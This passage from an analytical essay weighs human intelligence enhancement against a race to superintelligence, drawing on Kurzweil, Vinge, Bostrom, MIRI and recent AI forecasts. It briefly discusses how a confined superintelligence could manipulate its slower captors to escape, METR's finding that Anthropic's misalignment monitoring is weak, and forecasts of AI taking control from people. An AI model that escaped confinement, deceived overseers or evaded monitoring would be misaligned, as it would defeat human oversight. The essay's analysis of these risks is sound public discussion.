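Kurzweil did not expect these obstacles to matter much. He told More that halting scientific progress was "essentially impossible" because belief in progress is so deeply ingrained in civilization. He said legal and ethical barriers to particular technologies were "rather like stones in the river of advancement," and progress would flow around them.

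He took the same view at his debate with Stock a few weeks later. According to Reason, he said ethical concerns were all about biology and that "you don't see demonstrations against computer technologies." Leon Fuerth, who had been Al Gore's national security adviser, led a session afterwards and disagreed. He said the speakers acted as though government were not part of their lives. He warned that the American public would not "simply sit still" if a small elite tried to upload itself into paradise.

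Heritable gene editing is a hard test of Kurzweil's claim. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui, who had made the first gene-edited babies, to three years in prison. A 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that none of the 96 countries with relevant policies explicitly allowed starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and 75 prohibited it, five of them with exceptions. Since 2015 the US Congress has used its spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials of heritable editing.

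Some companies have looked for ways around the laws against editing human embryos. American companies sell embryo selection, which involves no editing, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Preventive, a start-up with money from Sam Altman, was considering research in countries with looser rules. But selection is a much weaker substitute for editing, and the laws have blocked editing for years in most rich countries. Progress would have been slow even without them, because editing isn't yet safe.

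AI has faced a much smaller obstacle. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, but they were available again on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

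Kurzweil could fairly call a 19-day delay a minor obstacle. But Fuerth was right that government would get involved, and an official who can remove a model for 19 days can presumably remove it for longer. Computer technology is also no longer free from protest. In 2025, demonstrators went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Kurzweil was talking about progress as a whole, which can continue even if one branch of it stops. That doesn't help people who hope to be enhanced by the branch that stopped. So far, governments have held back heritable gene editing for years and advanced AI for weeks, so the AI route has a political advantage as well as technical ones.

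### AI that does not share human aims

Most of these obstacles would only delay the future that transhumanists want, but a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals could prevent it permanently. Researchers call the problem of making an AI pursue the goals people intend "alignment."

Good had assumed the machine would be docile. Vinge considered two ways to make one safe and rejected both. The first was to confine it. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. Within a few years of their own time, the prisoners could surely think of "helpful advice" that would also free them. For the captors, three years of the prisoners' planning would last about a minute and a half.

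The other safeguard was to build strict rules into the machine. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to make it safe would also make it less capable, so competition would favor more dangerous versions. This is the more worrying argument, because it only requires companies or countries that want to win, even if the AI never tries to escape.

The best outside assessment of the current danger is METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

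METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. It had also seen examples, withheld from the public version, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. A low risk that depends on limited capabilities won't stay low as models improve, unless safeguards and alignment improve too. However, the review does not show that catastrophe is likely, and it leaves open how hard alignment will be, the question transhumanists disagree about most.

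### Stopping AI to raise human intelligence first

Yudkowsky still thinks human enhancement will come too late if nobody intervenes, but he now wants governments to hold AI back. According to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, want a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it, and research into better algorithms.

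MIRI's researchers have drafted an agreement for this purpose. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power anyone can use to train an AI, track the chips, and prohibit research that leads toward superintelligence. The researchers believe this would work technically if countries adopted it today, but acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

The ban would have no end date, yet Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want people to build superintelligence eventually. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that alignment doesn't look fundamentally unsolvable. But they say humans are nowhere near solving it, and aren't intelligent enough for confidence in a solution to be good evidence that it works. Smarter people might solve the problem, or at least recognize when they had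 failed.

This position does not fit the usual divisions among transhumanists. Treder (2009), in *Technoprogressives and Transhumanists*, sorted them by how quickly they want new technologies and how many people they think should benefit. His speeds ranged from "don't pursue at all," which he associated with hard-line opponents of transhumanism, to "full speed ahead." Yudkowsky wants nearly the slowest speed for AI and a fast one for human enhancement.

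Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician, has done the most to develop the second half of the plan. He spent seven years at MIRI before concluding that neither he nor anyone else was smart enough to solve alignment, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?*. He then co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project to work toward engineering more intelligent children. In Doom Debates' *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025), he also calls for people to stop developing human-level AI and to stigmatize it.

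In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons why human intelligence amplification would make extinction by AI less likely:

- Reversal: making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk, and it would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence were exactly the best one. More intelligence would therefore probably help.
- Difficulty: a safe superintelligence has to work the first time, whereas someone who builds a dangerous one can keep trying until it works. Problems that allow only one attempt depend more on understanding, so extra intelligence should help safety more.
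- Motive: if millions of geniuses were already curing diseases, people would have less reason to gamble on AI.
- Persuasion: AI researchers would find it harder to dismiss warnings from people who were plainly smarter and better informed than they were.

The argument from difficulty is the strongest, because it explains why intelligence would help more than money. Persuasion looks weaker. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected AI researchers, have been warning about extinction since 2023, and the companies have kept developing AI. The argument from motive would also be slow to have any effect, since the geniuses would first have to be born.

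### Can a ban last long enough?

Benson-Tilsen wants gains of 30 to 50 IQ points, far more than the roughly 7 that companies now claim for embryo selection. The methods that might produce such gains do not yet work in humans. In the discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, one reader guessed that gains of even 20 or 30 points were about 50 years away. Someone suggested in reply that the technology could be ready in 5 to 10 years with $200 million to $1 billion in funding.

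Even on the optimistic estimate, the children would need about 25 years to grow up and train. They would start work on alignment between 2056 and 2061, so a ban on superintelligence would have to last at least 30 years. Enhancing adults would be faster if anyone knew how, but Benson-Tilsen doubts it would save much time. Researchers can learn which genes matter from the many people already alive, but they have no comparable data on which changes to an adult brain would help.

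He has a reply to people who think this is hopeless. Suppose that each year brings a 5 percent chance of dangerous AI, and that enhanced people would end the danger once they were ready. Having them ready in 40 years instead of 50 would reduce the total risk by about 5 percentage points. At 10 percent a year, the reduction would be about 1 point, which is still a lot if extinction is at stake. At 30 percent a year, it would be less than one in a million, because dangerous AI would almost certainly have arrived long before. The plan therefore depends on the ban unless AI is much further off than the companies expect.

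Vinge thought bans were useless because advances in automation offer such great economic and military advantages that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first." The history of gene editing suggests that he was too pessimistic about bans in general, but a better AI can help a country's economy and army at once, whereas an edited baby gives it no advantage for decades.

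A ban on AI is easier in one respect, because developers train the leading models in enormous data centers, which use too much power to hide easily. *HIA and X-risk part 2* calls this kind of work "Red" research and contrasts it with "Blue" research, the search for new theoretical ideas. Inspectors would struggle to detect Blue research because it needs only ordinary computers and conversation.

Research on algorithms could gradually make a limit on computing power ineffective. If the computing power needed for a given result keeps falling by a factor of about 2.5 each year, a developer will need only about one ten-thousandth as much in ten years. This is why Yudkowsky and MIRI want to ban research on algorithms too, but enforcing that ban would require policing ideas as well as data centers.

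Bostrom lists many ways a pause could do harm. It could drive work underground or into the military, or leave the field to less cooperative countries. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI could suddenly become far more powerful when the pause ended. A system strict enough to prevent these outcomes might become totalitarian, or might prevent superintelligence forever. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead to take extra precautions, because that kind of pause ends when a rival catches up. But such leads last only months, which is far too short to raise an enhanced child.

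### Whether smarter people would be safer

Even if a ban held, smarter people might make matters worse. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen lists reasons to think so, some of which he doesn't accept. The most serious is that enhanced people might speed up AI more than alignment. Research on making AI more capable offers many experiments, and large numbers of people can work on it at once. Alignment research offers less feedback, is harder to divide up and depends more on qualities such as patience and humility, which IQ tests don't measure.

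Speeding up AI and alignment research equally would not be enough. Suppose superintelligence is 10 years away and a solution to alignment is 30. If enhanced people doubled the speed of both, superintelligence would arrive in 5 years, still ahead of the solution, which would take 15. In this example, enhanced people would have to speed up alignment research by more than three times as much as AI, or persuade everyone to stop developing AI.

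He also worries that people might become "more capable but not wiser." A three-year-old who suddenly gained an adult's strength and self-control would do little damage, but one who gained only the strength would be a disaster. A reader of the essay made the point with existing people, noting that millions have an IQ above 145 and almost none of them work on the danger from AI. If intelligence helped much with choosing what to work on, more of them should be doing so. They had many other good reasons for their career choices, but those choices are still a difficulty for a plan that relies on enhanced people choosing to work on AI danger.

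The reversal argument has a gap here as well. Laws, schools and professions have adapted to people of roughly today's intelligence, so a rapid change in either direction might disrupt them. If so, there would be a reason for the present level to be the safest in the short run.

One of Vinge's reviewers feared that enhancing individual humans would create a "rather sinister elite." Vinge took this seriously because humans evolved to treat competition as deadly. He thought a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one "based on fang and talon." In his 2010 notes, he wrote that many enthusiasts consider amplification "a safe and comforting path," but he didn't think it would be especially safe if it came abruptly, and he was more hopeful about a gradual version.

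Benson-Tilsen's answer is to make enhancement available to everyone. He thinks restricting it to people of good character would be impractical and wrong. But the first enhanced children would still be a small group, and he accepts that they might all make the same mistakes, trust themselves too much and be trusted too much by others. This objection applies more strongly to Yudkowsky and Soares, who, according to Bostrom, want a small team of engineered geniuses. Such a team would be easier to create than a whole enhanced generation but harder for anyone else to check.

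Advocates of enhancement can point out that AI also creates an elite, because a few unelected companies control the leading models. Enhanced children would at least grow up in many different families, over many years, among people who could get to know them. Whether that makes them less sinister than a superintelligence would depend on the superintelligence's aims, and METR's review shows that outsiders can confirm little so far about the aims of AI.

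### What the delay would cost

A long ban could also lead to many deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, so more than 1.8 billion would die in 30 years at the present rate. A friendly superintelligence might save many of them by curing aging and disease. Bostrom therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

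His simplest calculation gives people now alive an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. If it cured aging, and people kept the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, they could expect about 1,400. Suppose that building it has a probability x of killing everyone immediately. It still increases life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 percent. But the threshold depends heavily on the cure for aging. If superintelligence extended the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 percent.

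It may be better still to wait while researchers reduce the risk. In Bostrom's basic model of timing, the best delay is:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk of launching today, and r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 without superintelligence and m₁ = 1/1,400 with it. If the formula gives a negative number, waiting doesn't help.

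| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1 percent a year | Risk falls 10 percent a year | Risk falls 50 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | No delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50 percent | No delay | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80 percent | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |
| 95 percent | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |

Only the 31-year delay would give a generation of enhanced children time to grow up. The model recommends waiting that long only if the initial risk is 95 percent and progress on safety is very slow, which is close to what Yudkowsky believes. He and Bostrom therefore disagree less than one might expect about how long to wait. But after those 31 years the risk would still be 69 percent. The model would recommend launching anyway, because 1,400 years of life is such a large gain, while Yudkowsky would surely refuse.

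The table also assumes steady progress, whereas enhanced people would contribute nothing for decades and then perhaps a great deal. Someone confident that enhanced people would solve alignment could justify waiting for them even if ordinary researchers were making no progress.

An even larger assumption is that only people alive today count. Bostrom chose this perspective deliberately and left the interests of future generations for later work. If those interests count equally, extinction would destroy far more than the lives of eight billion people, and even a slight reduction in the risk would justify a delay of a few decades. He had argued in 2003 that very long delays could be worthwhile on that view. Much of the dispute over delay is therefore about ethics, and better forecasts of AI would not settle it.

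People alive today would not all choose the same date either. Bostrom points out that the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy, who can wait for better odds. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, calls the paper's support for faster AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

In Bostrom's more elaborate models, the best strategy is to move quickly until human-level AI exists, then pause for a few months or years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He argues that safety researchers would learn fastest during the pause because they could test the real system and get its help. This is plausible, but METR's review is a reason for caution, since it found Anthropic's evidence far from adequate even though Anthropic can already study its own powerful models directly.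 Such a pause would also be much too short for human enhancement to contribute.

Older transhumanists remain divided along these lines. Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026) summarizes a Humanity+ debate held that January. Yudkowsky argued that building a superintelligence nobody understands would kill everyone, while More replied that too much caution could itself threaten humanity's survival. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg thought several imperfect layers of defense might be enough.

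David Wood, who has a part-time role at the foundation behind experiments to rejuvenate middle-aged mice, argues in *Removing the pressure to rush* (2026) that the experiments would reduce the danger from AI, because success would weaken the case for rushing to build it. Bostrom's models support the general idea. He calculates that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, a 50-year wait would carry less risk of death than a 10-year wait does now. A treatment for aging would therefore help the enhancement-first plan even if it did nothing for intelligence, because far more people could survive the wait for the enhanced children to grow up.

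## How the dated forecasts have fared

Any plan to enhance people before superintelligence arrives depends on how soon that will be. Transhumanists and their predecessors have predicted dates since 1965, and many of those dates are now close enough to check.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, "more probable than not" | Wrong |
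| Vinge, 1993 | "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030" | Open, with four years left |
| Vinge, 1993 | Amplification is "a much easier road" than pure AI | Wrong so far |
| Kurzweil, 2002 | The computing power of a brain for $1,000 "around the year 2023" | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 2002 | The brain "fully reverse engineered" by 2029 | Very unlikely |
| Kurzweil, 2002 | A machine passes the Turing test by 2029 | Likely, since AI already passes short versions |
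| Kurzweil, 2002 | The Singularity "at around 2045" | Open |
| More, 2002 | The Singularity "not earlier than 2020 and probably not later than 2100," most likely around mid-century | Open |
| Stock, 2002, in Reason | People are "still not going to become cyborgs" any time soon | Right so far |
| Stock, 2002, in Reason | New drugs without side effects will soon keep people happy | Wrong so far |

### Dates and routes

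Vinge knew that similar forecasts had a poor record. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge named specific years to keep his own date from moving later as time passed.

Vinge forecast that greater-than-human intelligence would drive progress. AI now does this in parts of mathematics, but people still steer most AI research, so the forecast still seems open. If AI reaches that point by the end of 2030, Vinge will have been right about the date but wrong about which route was easier. In his 2010 notes, he kept the same dates but wrote that, in this context, biological life "doesn't have legs," a judgment that has held up well.

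Max More's window is 80 years wide, so a wide range of dates would fit it. Kurzweil calculated that his best guess for the Singularity and More's were only about five years apart. More's views on the route are easier to test. He thought the Singularity more likely to come from networks or close interfaces than from a single runaway AI, and he expected biology to augment human intelligence in the early stages. So far, AI has advanced much further than interfaces, and biology has contributed very little to augmenting intelligence.

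Stock gave no years for his forecasts in the debate, which makes them hard to score. He was right that healthy people would not soon have computers in their brains. The happiness drugs he predicted have not appeared. American regulators approved esketamine, a nasal spray, for severe depression in 2019. It can make patients feel detached from reality, and they have to stay under observation for two hours after each dose.

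His best forecast may be from his book of the same year, where he wrote that germline engineering was perhaps a decade or two away. The first gene-edited babies were born 16 years later, in 2018. But he had not expected governments to stop the technology at that point, and so far they have.

### Kurzweil's bet on the Turing test

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass by the end of 2029. *How hard should the Turing test be?* gives the stake as $20,000, and Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules:

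1. Three judges each chat for two hours with the computer and for two hours with each of three people, which makes 24 hours of interviews.
2. The computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human.
3. The judges also rank all four candidates from least to most human, and the computer must do at least as well as two of the three people.

The rules exclude people with brain implants or genetic enhancements, so that the machine has to match the humans of 2001.

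AI has passed much shorter tests. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants chat for five minutes with a person and an AI at the same time. Participants picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when the researchers told it to adopt a humanlike persona. They picked GPT-4o, which did not have those instructions, 21 percent of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s. According to Popular AI (2026), in *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how*, the study appeared in a leading scientific journal in May 2026, and GPT-5 also passed a version of the test.

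The result does not seem to depend on English. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes 36 games in Finnish, in which judges ended up right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times. The researchers had predicted that judges would do better than chance.

Longer conversations make the test harder for a machine to pass. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025) removed the time limit, and only one participant mistook the AI for a person. The study used GPT-4, which is several generations old, so a current model would probably do better. Still, the bet gives each judge 24 times as long as Jones and Bergen did.

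Kurzweil has been strict about what counts as passing the Turing test. In 2014 he rejected a claim that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed, and *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of dubious claims. In October 2025, the 525 people who had answered Barnett's question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) on the forecasting website Metaculus put his chances of winning at 85 percent.

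Kurzweil could lose his bet with Kapor even if his date for human-level AI is about right. A computer that can prove hard theorems would have to hide that ability for two hours to pass as an ordinary person, and companies have little reason to train a model to do so.

### AI on time, hardware and brain science late

Kurzweil based the date on two other forecasts, and neither has done well. The first was that $1,000 of hardware would match the brain's computing power around 2023. He estimated that power at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection.

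An earlier version of the forecast had already failed. *Kurzweil's bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a blog post, found that a desktop computer costing more than $10,000 fell short of the same target by a factor of about 1,000. By 2023 the gap was smaller. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that cost $1,599 at launch, does about 83 trillion standard calculations per second, or 52 trillion for every $1,000, which is still too few by a factor of nearly 400. The factor is about 50 if one counts the less precise calculations that AI can use.

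Kurzweil argued that errors of this size matter little because exponential growth soon makes up for them. Making up a factor of 400 takes about nine years at one doubling a year, which was his estimate of the rate in 2002, and about 17 years at one doubling every two years.

The second forecast was that scientists would reverse-engineer the brain by 2029 and so obtain "the software of human intelligence." Kurzweil called this conservative and said that researchers had already reverse-engineered at least two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. As of 2026, researchers have mapped the wiring of a fly's entire brain but only a tiny fraction of a human one, and a wiring map is only part of the reverse-engineering he predicted.

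Kurzweil deserves credit for a date that most people thought absurd in 2002. But AI progressed without the cheap brain-scale computers or the theory of the brain that he expected, so his success with that date is weak evidence for his other dates, especially those that depend on nanotechnology or on understanding the brain.

### How other people have scored Kurzweil

Kurzweil has made so many predictions that his overall record can also be assessed. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) asked volunteers to rate 172 predictions about 2009 from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, using a five-point scale from true to false. A second group rated them through a volunteering website. In 2020, 34 more volunteers did the same for 105 of the book's predictions about 2019.

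| Who scored them | Year predicted | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil himself | 2009 | 86 percent (127 of 147) | Not given |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42 percent | 46 percent |
| Volunteers on the website | 2009 | 30 percent | 57 percent |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | About 24 percent | About 65 percent |

The wording of Kurzweil's predictions partly explains the gap between his score for them and everyone else's. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* criticizes them as hard to assess, and the volunteers could not decide how to score about one in ten.

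The volunteers' scores have problems too. The instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told them to ignore how obvious a prediction was, so "People will breathe oxygen" would have counted as a success. Many of the predictions are also correlated. The volunteers were unanimous that five predictions for 2019 were false, and all five concerned realistic virtual contact between people, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images. The predictions that most meetings and most teaching would be remote were false in 2019 but came true a year later because of the pandemic.

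Kurzweil's accuracy on each type of technology seems to matter more than his overall percentage. One reader of Armstrong's results observed that Kurzweil overestimated change in hardware and biology but predicted software much better. For example, speech recognition and automatic translation arrived roughly as he described, but computer chips made of carbon nanotubes did not.

This makes it hard to correct his remaining forecasts with a simple rule. If his dates were always ten years too early, human-level AI would arrive in 2039 and the merger in 2055. If everything took twice as long as he expected in 2002, the dates would be 2056 and 2088. Either rule might work for nanobots, but both seem to put human-level AI too late.

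Kurzweil now also expects that by 2032 medicine will reach "longevity escape velocity", the point at which it adds at least a year of healthy life for every year that passes (Gefen, 2026, *'By 2032, we will defeat aging'*). Scientists are far from convinced. Kurzweil's forecasting record gives transhumanists little reason to rely on this date, although AI might now speed up biological research more than it did before 2019.

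### What experts say about the route

Surveys usually ask when advanced AI will arrive, and rarely ask whether something else might get there first. Emerj's *How Will We Reach the Singularity?* is an exception. The company asked 32 researchers with PhDs to describe in their own words how the Singularity would come about, then sorted the answers:

- 43 percent expected AI to develop general reasoning.
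- 24 percent expected AI to spread gradually into everything people do.
- 19 percent expected humans and machines to merge.
- 8 percent described an intelligence explosion.
- One person expected brain emulations, and that was Robin Hanson.

Several others thought the Singularity would never happen. The AI researcher Roger Schank called it "nonsense."

Almost all the respondents worked in AI, and Emerj acknowledges that neuroscientists or nanotechnologists might have answered differently. That nearly a fifth chose a merger is therefore more surprising than that AI came first. But only five people chose a merger, and even if the respondents had been a random sample, the true share could easily be anywhere from 9 to 38 percent. The categories are also unclear, since an AI with general reasoning could cause an intelligence explosion.

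The five also disagreed about timing. Two expected the merger by 2035, one between 2036 and 2060, and two between 2061 and 2100. All five answered before the AI advances of 2026.

There seems to be no comparable survey of transhumanists. The poll of Extropians that Hughes cited was about their politics. Nobody can therefore say how many transhumanists hold each view in this debate, only which views their best-known writers have defended.

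### Current forecasts

The most closely watched forecasts now come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent. They considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, but thought it more likely than not to come later.

Unlike Kurzweil, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own group's forecasts fairly harshly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 percent of the pace in the scenario, and they later raised this estimate to about 75 percent.

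They nevertheless moved their forecasts earlier during 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it to write code. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a slight further change.

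Then METR estimated in October that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, responded with much shorter forecasts, which assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down:

- A superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. At that point a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
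- AI that outperforms top experts at virtually every task has a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028.

Less than three months earlier, the group member with the earliest forecast had put the chance of reaching the first milestone before 2029 at only 50%.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods, whose central dates for the superhuman researcher ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028. The methods share assumptions and some data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. METR's estimate, which is shaky, influenced the forecast most. One report moved the forecast this far, so the next could move it back. In the group's own model, so much acceleration by November had less than a 4 percent chance, and the group has not worked out why the model was wrong.

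Other forecasts vary widely. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take control from people within 6 to 12 months. At the cautious end, *Monday AI Radar 18* reported in March that Toby Ord's 80 percent range for human-level AI ran from 3 to 100 years. Enhanced children could still grow up within that range, but the AI Futures Project's dates leave no time for any route that has not already begun to work.

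Nearly all of these forecasts concern AI and give no date by which enhanced people, uploads or a network that depends on its human members will become superintelligent. Kurzweil is the main exception. He has kept his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the merger of humans with AI, so he too expects AI to come first.
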